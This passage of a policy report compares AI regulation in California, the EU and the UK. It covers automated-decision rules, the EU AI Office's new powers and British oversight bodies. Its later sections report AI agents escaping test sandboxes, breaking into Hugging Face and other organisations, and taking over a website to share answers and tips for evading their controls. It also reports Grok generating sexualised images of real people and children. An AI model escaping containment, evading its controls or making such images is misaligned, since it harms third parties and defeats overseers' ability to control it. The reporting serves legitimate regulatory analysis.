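| Significant decisions | Finance, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, work, healthcare, essential goods and services | Finance, housing, education, work, healthcare |
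| Other uses that required notice and an opt-out | Certain profiling, behavioural advertising and training | None |
| "Artificial intelligence" | Defined | Deleted |

To pass the test, the human reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

Suppose software ranks an employer's job applicants and a recruiter then chooses whom to interview. The November 2024 proposal would have covered the software if its ranking was a primary factor in the recruiter's choice. The employer would have had to notify applicants beforehand, explain the ranking on request and let them opt out unless an exception applied. The exception for hiring would have required the employer to evaluate the software for accuracy and discrimination first.

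Under the final rules, the answer depends on what the recruiter does. A recruiter who understands the ranking, reads the applications and can choose someone ranked 300th is making a human decision, so the software isn't covered. If the recruiter opens only the top 20 applications, the software has in effect rejected the other 480 people, and the rules probably apply. The agency used similar reasoning in CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* when it refused businesses' request to exempt the search software that recruiters use. It said such software would be covered if it made a significant decision without human involvement.

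Even then, the 480 might have no right to opt out. National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology* explains that an employer can refuse an opt-out request if it uses the tool only to assess whether people can do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The final rules no longer require the employer to evaluate the tool beforehand to show this.

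Critics of the change warned that businesses would add a token human reviewer to escape the rules, as they said companies had done with New York City's hiring law. They also cited research showing that people rely too heavily on automated recommendations. The agency replied that a reviewer must take the time needed to analyse the output, and that a business can't exempt itself just by claiming human involvement. That is a fair legal answer, but in practice a rejected applicant who gets no notice has little reason to suspect that software was involved, so the agency may never receive a complaint.

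Deleting "artificial intelligence" mattered much less than changing "facilitate" to "replace". The agency says that even without the term, the rules still apply when an AI system makes the decision. But the agency also narrowed its risk assessment requirements by dropping language on generative models and deepfakes.

### What the rules were expected to cost

The agency halved its estimate of the cost to businesses after it changed the rules.

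| Estimate | November 2024 proposal | Final rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct cost in the first year | $3.5 billion | About $1.2 billion |
| Direct cost over ten years | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Jobs lost in the first year | 98,000 | 92,000 |
| Benefits over ten years | $186 billion | $282 billion |

These figures are for the whole package, and cybersecurity audits account for 71% of the final cost. ADMT accounts for 9%, or about $448 million over ten years. To estimate that part, the agency started with the 52,326 businesses that the privacy law covers and assumed that 10% of them, or 5,233, would use ADMT for significant decisions. The average cost for each would be

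$448 million ÷ 5,233 ≈ $86,000

over ten years. The agency based the 10% on its own "knowledge and expertise", without a survey, so the true number of firms could be very different.

Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports that the changes cut the projected cost of the rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) by 83%. Some of the other savings came from a new assumption that would have lowered the estimate for the original proposal too. The agency had expected audits to take 30% less time at businesses that already used a standard security framework. It then decided that every business should already be using one and applied the reduction to all of them.

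The other figures are harder to believe. Estimated costs fell by half, but predicted job losses fell by only 6%. Estimated benefits rose by about $96 billion even though the agency had weakened and delayed the audits. CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* lists a "less stringent" alternative that would cost $7.8 billion, more than the rules themselves, presumably because nobody updated the comparison. CalChamber called the analysis "paper-thin". The criticism has some merit, because all of the quantified benefits come from preventing cybercrime, so the analysis can't show whether the ADMT rules are worth their cost.

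### Whether the agency exceeded its mandate

The legislators' broadest claim was wrong. Proposition 24 required the agency to regulate automated decisions that use personal information, and many of the systems that make such decisions are AI. The agency therefore had power over those uses, even though the statute didn't mention AI.

The argument from European law is also weaker than it looks. According to the business letter, voters meant to leave out whatever parts of the European text Proposition 24 omits. The letter therefore objects to the category of "significant" decisions, because the European law has such a test and the California clause does not. But the California clause also omits the European text's word "solely", so by the same reasoning voters chose not to limit the rules to fully automated decisions. The agency made a similar point when it denied that its power is limited to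 such decisions. The statute's reference to profiling also supports the agency's position, because profiling includes predicting how someone will perform at work, whoever makes the final decision.

The critics had a better case against the broadest parts of the drafts. The 2023 wording would probably have covered a spreadsheet that helps a manager compare employees, which is hard to describe as automated decision-making. Requirements to check whether tools were accurate and fair also went beyond a right to access information or opt out. To justify them, the agency had to rely on its power over risk assessments or its general power to further the purposes of a privacy law, and a court might not have read either that broadly. Alastair Mactaggart, who led the campaign for Proposition 24 and sits on the agency's board, said at a November 2024 meeting that the agency should focus on its privacy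 mandate. The early drafts did go somewhat beyond that mandate, although a rule covering software that largely determines who gets a job or a loan was a defensible reading of the statute.

No court or other neutral body decided the legal question. The Office of Administrative Law checks whether an agency has authority for its regulations, but it reviewed only the narrowed text, so its approval doesn't show whether it would have approved the November 2024 version. The Legislature could have tried to settle the question by statute, but the 18 members sent a letter instead. The agency's own board made the cuts under heavy pressure from politicians and businesses.

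It's hard to say whose pressure mattered most. KQED reports that at a board meeting in early April, before the governor's letter, Mactaggart worried that industry lawsuits could overwhelm the agency's small staff with paperwork, so the threat of litigation may have influenced the outcome even though no court heard a case. Elected officials may also have had influence because they appoint the board's members. Vinhcent Le, a member whom the unions and privacy groups considered a champion of strong rules, had lost his seat in January.

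This kind of check works quickly, but it favours whoever can apply the most pressure, and it doesn't settle how far the agency's power goes. The agency never conceded that it lacked authority. It said it was narrowing the definition to simplify things for businesses "at this time" and may revisit it. A future board could therefore try to restore "substantially facilitate" without a new law, reopening the dispute.

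### The rules in 2026 and the state's civil rights rules

The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements, according to Taft's *Reminder* (2026). The agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, and the Attorney General can both enforce the regulations, with fines of up to $7,988 for each intentional violation. In August the agency's audit division named ADMT a future priority (Mondaq's *California Privacy Regulators Signal Increased Scrutiny Of Opt-Out Preference Signals*). The board advanced further amendments in November, including identity checks for people who appeal an automated decision, according to Legal 500's *Proposed CCPA Regulations Advanced By CalPrivacy* (2026).

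The agency may struggle to do this job well. It estimated that the whole package would add only about $129,000 in ongoing costs for handling complaints and filings, which might pay for one member of staff. The narrower definition helps because it covers 5,233 firms rather than most of the 52,326, but that is still a lot to oversee.

Employers must also follow rules from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, which apply anti-discrimination law to automated systems used in employment. These rules still cover systems that facilitate human decisions. If the recruiter reads every application, the privacy rules may not cover the ranking software, but the employer is still liable under the civil rights rules if the software discriminates. This answers part of the critics' complaint about the narrower definition, but it doesn't give applicants the notice and explanation that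 the November 2024 proposal would have. Without those, applicants may not know they have a discrimination claim.

If the software rejects people without human involvement, both sets of rules apply. An employer that wants to refuse opt-outs under the hiring exception must then use a tool that doesn't unlawfully discriminate. To enforce that condition, the privacy agency would have to decide whether the tool discriminates. Under the business letter's proposal, that question would be left to civil rights officials. The two bodies have aligned some of their wording on which ordinary tools are exempt, but they could still reach different conclusions about the same hiring software.

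## The EU AI Office: a remit widened in 2026

Unlike California's privacy agency, whose remit shrank without any change to its statute, the EU's AI Office gained powers because legislators amended the law. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and its main job under the AI Act of 2024 was to supervise companies that develop general-purpose models. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, in which national governments vote, gave it sole charge of many products built on those models. The change took effect less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in raised the question of whether the Act applies to a model still in testing, which the amendment hadn't addressed.

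### Models for Brussels, systems for national authorities

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained network, such as GPT-6. A system is something people can use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and it usually combines a model with other software. The Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale meet EU safety law, supervise most systems.

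There are practical reasons for this split. A few companies, mostly American, develop the most capable models, and 27 national inquiries into each of them would duplicate a lot of work. Systems are far more numerous, and many serve a single country in its own language. But the split doesn't suit the big developers' chatbots well, because an investigator looking into why a chatbot gave dangerous advice may have to examine both the product and the model. The original Article 75 therefore let the Office supervise a system if the same company had developed both the system and its model. It didn't specify whether national authorities could also act against that system.

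### The systemic-risk trigger

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties, such as publishing a summary of its training data. If a model poses systemic risks, its provider must also assess and reduce them, test the model and report serious incidents. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* lists these risks, which include weapons, cyber offences, manipulation, threats to basic rights and AI acting outside human control. This list is broader than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

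The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the current wording of the trigger. A model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition, or after it learns that the model will (European Commission, *Article 52*). With the notification, the provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk (Pinsent Masons). This argument has to rest on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The burden of proof is therefore on the company. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model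 once it finds out about it (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*).

Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the model is very good at breaking into computer systems. California's law would never cover it, but the Commission could designate it. That power is an advantage over a fixed threshold, provided somebody notices the model. The provider is legally required to notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, however little computing it used. Below 10^25 FLOP, though, the provider has no numerical test for whether its model qualifies, and little reason to check.

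The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a law it writes itself under powers from the legislature. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, which either can extend by another three, and either can revoke the power. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission said that a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies had models with systemic risk. It said it might update the threshold so that the rule kept singling out the most advanced models.

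The 2026 amendments left the threshold at 10^25, although dozens of models now exceed it. More providers therefore have a decent argument for an exemption, because a model can be over the threshold and still be years behind the frontier. If many of them make that argument, the "exceptional" rebuttal will become routine work for the Office. The Office can also concentrate on fewer companies than the threshold covers. In August, it sent its first questions about safety to about 10 companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

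### What the new Article 75 covers

The amending law is Regulation 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and the Office's new competence began on 2 August (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*).

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes the Office "exclusively competent" to enforce the Act for two groups of systems. The first consists of systems built on a general-purpose model, where the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. The second consists of systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act.

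Some systems in the first group stay with national authorities:

- systems related to products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as power supply and road traffic
- certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide
- systems for the administration of justice.

The Act's list of high-risk uses puts courts and elections under one heading, but the last exception mentions only courts, so the AI Office would supervise a model developer that built a tool for influencing voters. The exception for banks probably matters less than it seems, because it applies only to a bank whose own group trained the general-purpose model. National authorities already supervised banks that build on another company's model.

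The Office's exclusive power also applies mainly to the company that provides a system. A business that only uses the system answers to its national authority, unless it belongs to the same group as the provider.

| System | Who supervises its provider | Who supervises a business using it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model | AI Office | National authority |
| Hiring tool that a start-up builds on OpenAI's model | National authority | National authority |
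| Image generator that a very large platform develops for its own site | AI Office | AI Office |
| Start-up's chatbot inside a very large platform | AI Office | National authority |
| Medical software from the company that trained the underlying model | National authority | National authority |

One complaint can still involve two authorities. If the start-up's hiring tool discriminates because of a fault in OpenAI's model, the national authority can act against the start-up, but only the Office can act against OpenAI over the model.

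ChatGPT could fall into both of the Office's groups. In spring 2026 the Commission said ChatGPT should count as a large search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. The Office would supervise ChatGPT either way, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model behind it. But for a system inside a designated search engine, officials are supposed to start with the risk assessments and audits that the Act requires.

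The Office received stronger powers to go with the new work. It can demand documents, enter a company's premises in the EU, question staff and order the company to give it access to a system. It can take a system off the market after notifying the national authority concerned. It can also charge a company that has broken the rules for the cost of the investigation. A company that refuses to cooperate faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. For a company with €10 billion a year, that would be at most

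€10 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ €1.4 million a day.

However, most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The same amendments postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for products. For now, the Office will mostly enforce the Act's bans and its rules on labelling AI content.

### The case for centralising, and the case against

The Commission proposed the change, and the reasons are in the law's explanatory recitals. The Commission already supervises the models and enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms. If a national authority investigated a chatbot built into one of those platforms, it could reach a different conclusion from the Commission about much the same facts. Another reason in the recitals is the number of people these systems reach. Several governments had also been slow to set up their authorities, which strengthened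 the argument for doing more of the work in Brussels.

The drawback is that nobody else can enforce the Act against these systems if the Office does nothing. A national authority that suspects a breach can send the Office a reasoned request, which the Office must take into "utmost account". The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, and must explain why if it declines. Four months is a long time if a chatbot is giving children dangerous advice. A national authority might also know the language and the local complaints better than officials in Brussels.

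In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked for a clear boundary between the Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The final recitals leave AI systems used by those institutions with the Supervisor. The Office's exclusive competence covers only the AI Act, so a national data protection authority can still investigate ChatGPT under privacy law. If it wants documents that exist because of the AI Act, it must ask the body that supervises the system, which is now often the Office. The authority can still use its own powers to question the company directly.

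The limits on sharing information weaken the Commission's argument about coherence. Officials enforcing the Digital Services Act and those enforcing the AI Act may use each other's information only if the company agrees. This protects companies that handed over documents for a different purpose, but it also means two Commission teams could investigate the same chatbot without being able to share their evidence.

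### The ban on non-consensual sexual imagery

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the practices that the Act bans outright. Legislators added a ninth after users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited certain AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

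A "nudification" app breaks the ban because of its purpose alone. A general image generator breaks it only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical changes, and the provider has failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. A provider with good filters therefore wouldn't break the law just because one determined user got past them, but it would have to respond once it learned of the problem.

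A business that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making this material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so someone who makes such images privately would be subject to national criminal law instead. The ban on adult imagery also excludes cartoons and realistic pictures that don't expose intimate parts or show sexual activity, so a humiliating fake picture of a colleague in swimwear could fall outside it.

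Enforcement is split slightly awkwardly between the Office and national authorities. The Office would handle Grok, because the same corporate group develops the model, the chatbot and the platform X. But if a small company builds a nudification app on somebody else's open model, a national authority has to handle it. Authorities that governments were late in setting up may therefore be responsible for some of the worst apps.

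By the test used earlier, this addition isn't mission creep, at least procedurally, because legislators made the change openly and gave reasons. In the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), one government warned against duplicating existing EU law, apparently referring to this ban. Legislators considered overlap with criminal law, and the recitals note that governments can't punish the same conduct twice. Legislators were less thorough about whether the Office could take on the work. The law requires "adequate resources" for the Office but makes this subject to the normal budget process.

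### Machinery and the problem of double regulation

The Omnibus gave the Office more to do, but it also took some products largely out of the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation already covered the safety of industrial machines. A manufacturer that used AI to stop a robot arm when a worker came too close could have had to satisfy both laws for that one safety function.

The Act sorts product laws into two lists. Products covered by laws on the first list must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI along with their own safety rules. Products covered by laws on the second are mostly exempt from the Act, and the EU writes the AI requirements into their own safety law instead. Legislators moved machinery from the first list to the second. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must give consistent protection and apply by 2 August 2028, when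 the high-risk rules for other products begin.

Medical devices, lifts and the other products on the first list get narrower relief. The Commission can limit an AI Act requirement where the products' own laws protect people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit, and for which products. It might leave most of the duplication in place, or it could remove protections that the products' own laws turn out not to match.

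The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component, the category that makes the AI in many products high-risk. Software that only makes a machine faster or more convenient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone. A robot arm's emergency stop is still a safety component. A program that schedules the arm's maintenance could also be one, if a scheduling error would endanger someone.

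Mondaq reports that negotiators had expected to reach a deal on the Omnibus in late April, but disagreement over how to treat these products delayed it. Moving machinery to its own law removes an overlap, but it will create a gap if the new requirements are late or too weak. The EU has already postponed its high-risk rules once because the technical standards were late.

### The Office's staff

The Office had 145 staff in six teams when its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the unit that evaluates models as 36. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement,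 told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. Soares reports that the expansion depends on the EU's 2027 budget, although Fortune (2026) described it as already under way.

If the whole safety team worked only on the 10 or so companies that received safety questions, there would be about four people per company. That may be enough to read reports, but it isn't many for also testing several new models a year and investigating incidents. The Office can hire outside experts and ask national authorities to carry out inspections for it, though the second option is less useful where governments haven't finished setting up those authorities. Governments were supposed to name the authorities by August 2025, and the Omnibus cites their delays as one reason for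 postponing the high-risk rules.

Staff numbers also matter because the Commission until recently depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. By May 2026 it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the Mythos model without getting access, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Office can now demand access for an evaluation. By September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). ENISA's technical staff could reduce some of the Office's workload, although their expertise covers only one kind of systemic risk.

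### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, had broken out of a sealed environment for security tests. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that they found unknown software flaws and used them with stolen passwords to get into Hugging Face's servers, apparently looking for information that would help them in the test. More than 700 agents running on the two models took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

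Other cases soon followed. On 30 July Anthropic said that its Claude models had hacked into three organisations during security tests. A testing partner had set up the environment wrongly, giving Claude real internet access when it should have been in a simulation (KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*). In September researchers reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and used it to swap test answers and tips for getting around their controls (Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*).

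The EU's reporting rules worked better here than California's, which the state said didn't cover the break-in. Commission officials told Foo that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the July incidents before they became public. But Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told journalists in November that the Commission had learned of some other incidents from the press. She said the Commission still had no overall picture, partly because companies don't always know what their agents are doing.

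### Whether the Act covers testing

The Act, as quoted by Apollo Research, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it goes on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Neither provision was written for a model that moves itself from a closed test into the real world.

Commission officials have given different reasons why the Act might apply anyway. In September the Commission told MLex (2026) that using a model internally, as in these tests, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. In October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an official said that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

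Although it seems fair to developers, the October explanation would leave them with no duty under the Act to prevent a model from escaping, because the Act would begin to apply only when the model escaped. The Office could ask what the company did afterwards, but not about its more important failure to prevent the escape.

The argument about internal use avoids this problem but has less support in the text. Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, concludes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that the Act arguably does apply when a company uses a system internally, unless the company developed it solely for scientific research. Like Kwon and Casper, he relies partly on the Act's coverage of systems put into service for a provider's own use. But that wording doesn't extend to general-purpose models, which the Act covers when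 a provider places them on the market. Pistillo also thinks that testing before internal deployment arguably falls outside the Act. So even a fairly broad reading of the Act may not cover a security test on a model that nobody in the company is using yet.

The strongest argument may be that a provider's duty to manage systemic risk also covers development. Under the EU's code of practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic signed, companies agree to assess and reduce these risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The Commission appears to hold a similar view. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites sources who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company could answer that the code is voluntary and can't extend the Act to activity that the Act exempts.

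The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU when the break-in happened, the exemption wouldn't protect its tests of Sol, whether or not it covers tests of the unreleased model. MLex describes both models as unreleased, while Faegre Drinker uses the word only for the more powerful one, so the Commission will need to establish which models were available and when.

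Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging each case separately doesn't give companies enough legal certainty. If the exemption covers these incidents, he thinks the Act needs an update. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Dublin, argued that the Office couldn't remove a model from the European market even if the Act did apply, and that its strongest power is to impose fines. I think this somewhat understates its powers, since the Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model and fine the provider if it refuses. Scannell is right that withdrawal may not achieve much if people can still get the model online, and it would achieve even less against a model that nobody outside the company can use.

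### From questions to investigations

The Office first used its new powers on 29 August, when it sent companies formal requests for information (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). By 1 September it had written to more than 30 companies about safety or copyright, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of incidents, the models involved and which incidents happened in Europe. KultureGeek reports that the Commission received their replies on 24 November.

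Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. Officially, the Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The maximum fine for a breach of the rules on general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

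Timing might give the companies another defence. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine providers began only on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. A company could argue that the Commission can't punish it for what happened in July. The Commission might reply that the company's risk management was still inadequate in August, or rely on later incidents. A fine would probably reach the EU's Court of Justice, which could decide how far the research exemption goes.

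## The United Kingdom: a security institute, sector regulators and the Grok case

The UK separates testing AI models from enforcing the law on the companies that develop them, while the EU's AI Office does both. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a unit inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests the most capable models but can't compel a developer to do anything or punish it for refusing. Existing regulators have such powers, and they apply the laws they already enforce to AI. Ofcom, for example, enforces online safety law, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. A 2023 government white paper asked regulators to follow five common principles on AI, including fairness and transparency, but gave them no new powers.

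In January 2026 the regulators in this arrangement had to deal with Grok, a chatbot that xAI had built into the social network X. Users were asking it to undress real people in photographs, and it was doing so. Ofcom and the ICO both opened cases, but Ofcom found that part of the problem lay outside its remit.

### Testing without powers

AISI is well funded for a body of its kind. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, puts its annual budget at about £66 million, against $10 million for CAISI, its US counterpart. It also has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In April 2026 it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, at a time when the European Commission couldn't yet get access to the model. The best argument for the British design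 is probably that a developer may well share more with testers who can't fine it.

However, an agreement gives AISI access only while everyone involved is willing. The Trump administration at one point blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using frontier models. AISI had resumed testing by October, on models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British statute might not have changed the administration's decision, but it would have given AISI a legal claim on companies that do business in the UK.

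AISI also can't enforce its findings. If its tests suggested that a model was too dangerous to release, it could tell the developer and ministers, but no British regulator has a general power to delay the release. Developers told a House of Commons committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports the committee's finding that developers use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

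### From safety to security

Because no statute defines AISI's remit, a minister can change it with an announcement. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the institute would concentrate on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". When the government launched the institute in November 2023, its list of risks ranged from bias and misinformation to humans losing control of AI.

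Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and if he was right, the new name did little harm at the time. The objection is that if a fault in one popular model made many products discriminate, AISI would be the public body most likely to find it, but ministers have told it to concentrate on other things. The defence is that discrimination law already has enforcers, whereas few other public bodies could test whether a model helps people make weapons.

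The change was proper enough by the earlier test for mission creep, since a minister made it openly and gave reasons. But Parliament didn't vote on it, and another minister could reverse or add to it just as quickly. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI would help develop ways to contain AI agents that cause incidents. Narayan also raised the possibility of the UK extending its expertise into AI verification, meaning ways to check that AI follows rules and safety standards. Both ideas are sensible, but without a statute it's hard to tell when AISI has taken on too much.

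### A frontier law that hasn't arrived

The Labour government that took office in 2024 was expected to introduce an AI bill but had not done so by September 2026. That month, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress on the bill under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for an AI bill.

In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". For now, ministers plan to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is already before Parliament, and are looking at how to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Polo added that the reporting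 duty might apply only to operators of essential services. If so, a hospital attacked by an escaped AI agent would have to report the attack, but the company that lost control of the agent would not.

The Commons committee for business and science wants much more. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and lists ten weaknesses in the current safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to access models. It proposes a new regulator that could demand independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause risky training, block a deployment and suspend a service. AISI would stay separate and supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable. Technical knowledge and regulatory power would still sit in different bodies, but the new regulator would have powers over frontier models that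 no body has now.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one bill on the subject in September, without government support. Drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, it would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can seriously damage national security because it is able to get around or override human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This scope trigger depends entirely on capability. A developer could only be sure that a system was illegal after building it, so the bill would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors". Its second reading, the first real debate on a bill, was due on 13 November, but bills without government support rarely become law.

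### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

The British approach leaves most AI oversight to existing regulators and relies on them to coordinate. Ofcom, the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) joined the following year. A bank's chatbot could concern the ICO because it handles personal data, the FCA because it gives financial information, and the CMA if its supplier is dominant.

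The forum publishes a joint work plan and research on subjects such as algorithms. In April 2024 it began a one-year pilot called the AI and Digital Hub. A company whose product raised questions for more than one member could submit one query and get a joint informal answer. This arrangement is close to the coordination that Freeman and Rossi recommend.

The forum has no authority over its members. It can't open an investigation, impose a fine or order one member to leave a case to another. If the ICO and Ofcom interpret their laws in conflicting ways, only a court or Parliament can settle the conflict. The regulators for medicines and for equality aren't members, so even the forum's informal advice leaves out some of the uses of AI that worry people most. If a company falls outside all four members' remits, the forum can only point this out, because cooperation doesn't create new powers.

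### What happened with Grok

People can use Grok by tagging its account on X, where the answer appears as a public post, or through a separate app and website. In late December 2025, X users began posting photographs of women and children and telling Grok to put them in bikinis or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 of children. Over those 11 days, this comes to one image of a child every

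11 × 86,400 ÷ 23,000 ≈ 41 seconds.

Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026) takes these figures from a lawsuit by Virginia's attorney general. The attorney general also says in the suit that nearly 30% of the flagged images of children were still on X at least a week later.

The research group AI Forensics looked at 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. More than half of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. About 2% appeared to be 18 or younger, though the researchers used Google's Gemini model to judge age. Neither study used a legal definition, so some of the images they counted may have been lawful, but even a small fraction of 3 million would be a very large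 number of crimes.

In early January X limited image editing on the social network to paying subscribers. Virginia alleges that the separate app and website stayed free to use and could make even more graphic images. It also alleges that xAI's safety team had only two or three people before the company launched the image tool.

### Who investigated, and under which law

Regulators responded within days. Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to answer. On 7 January, the ICO asked X and xAI how they were complying with data protection law, according to its *Statement in response to Grok AI on X* (2026). The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026.

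Ofcom then opened a formal case on 12 January. On 16 January California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing to stop the images (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026)). A week later 35 attorneys general from US states and territories demanded, among other things, that the company delete existing images and let X users block Grok from editing their content (US Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI* (2026)). The Commission opened its own case on 26 January (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The ICO (2026) followed on 3 February, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), which leads on X for the whole EU, notified the company of its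 inquiry on 16 February.

French prosecutors had already been investigating X since January 2025 over claims that it manipulated its algorithms. They later expanded the investigation to include Grok's sexual deepfakes and Holocaust-denying posts, as NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content* explains.

| Who acted | Law | Question | Result to date |
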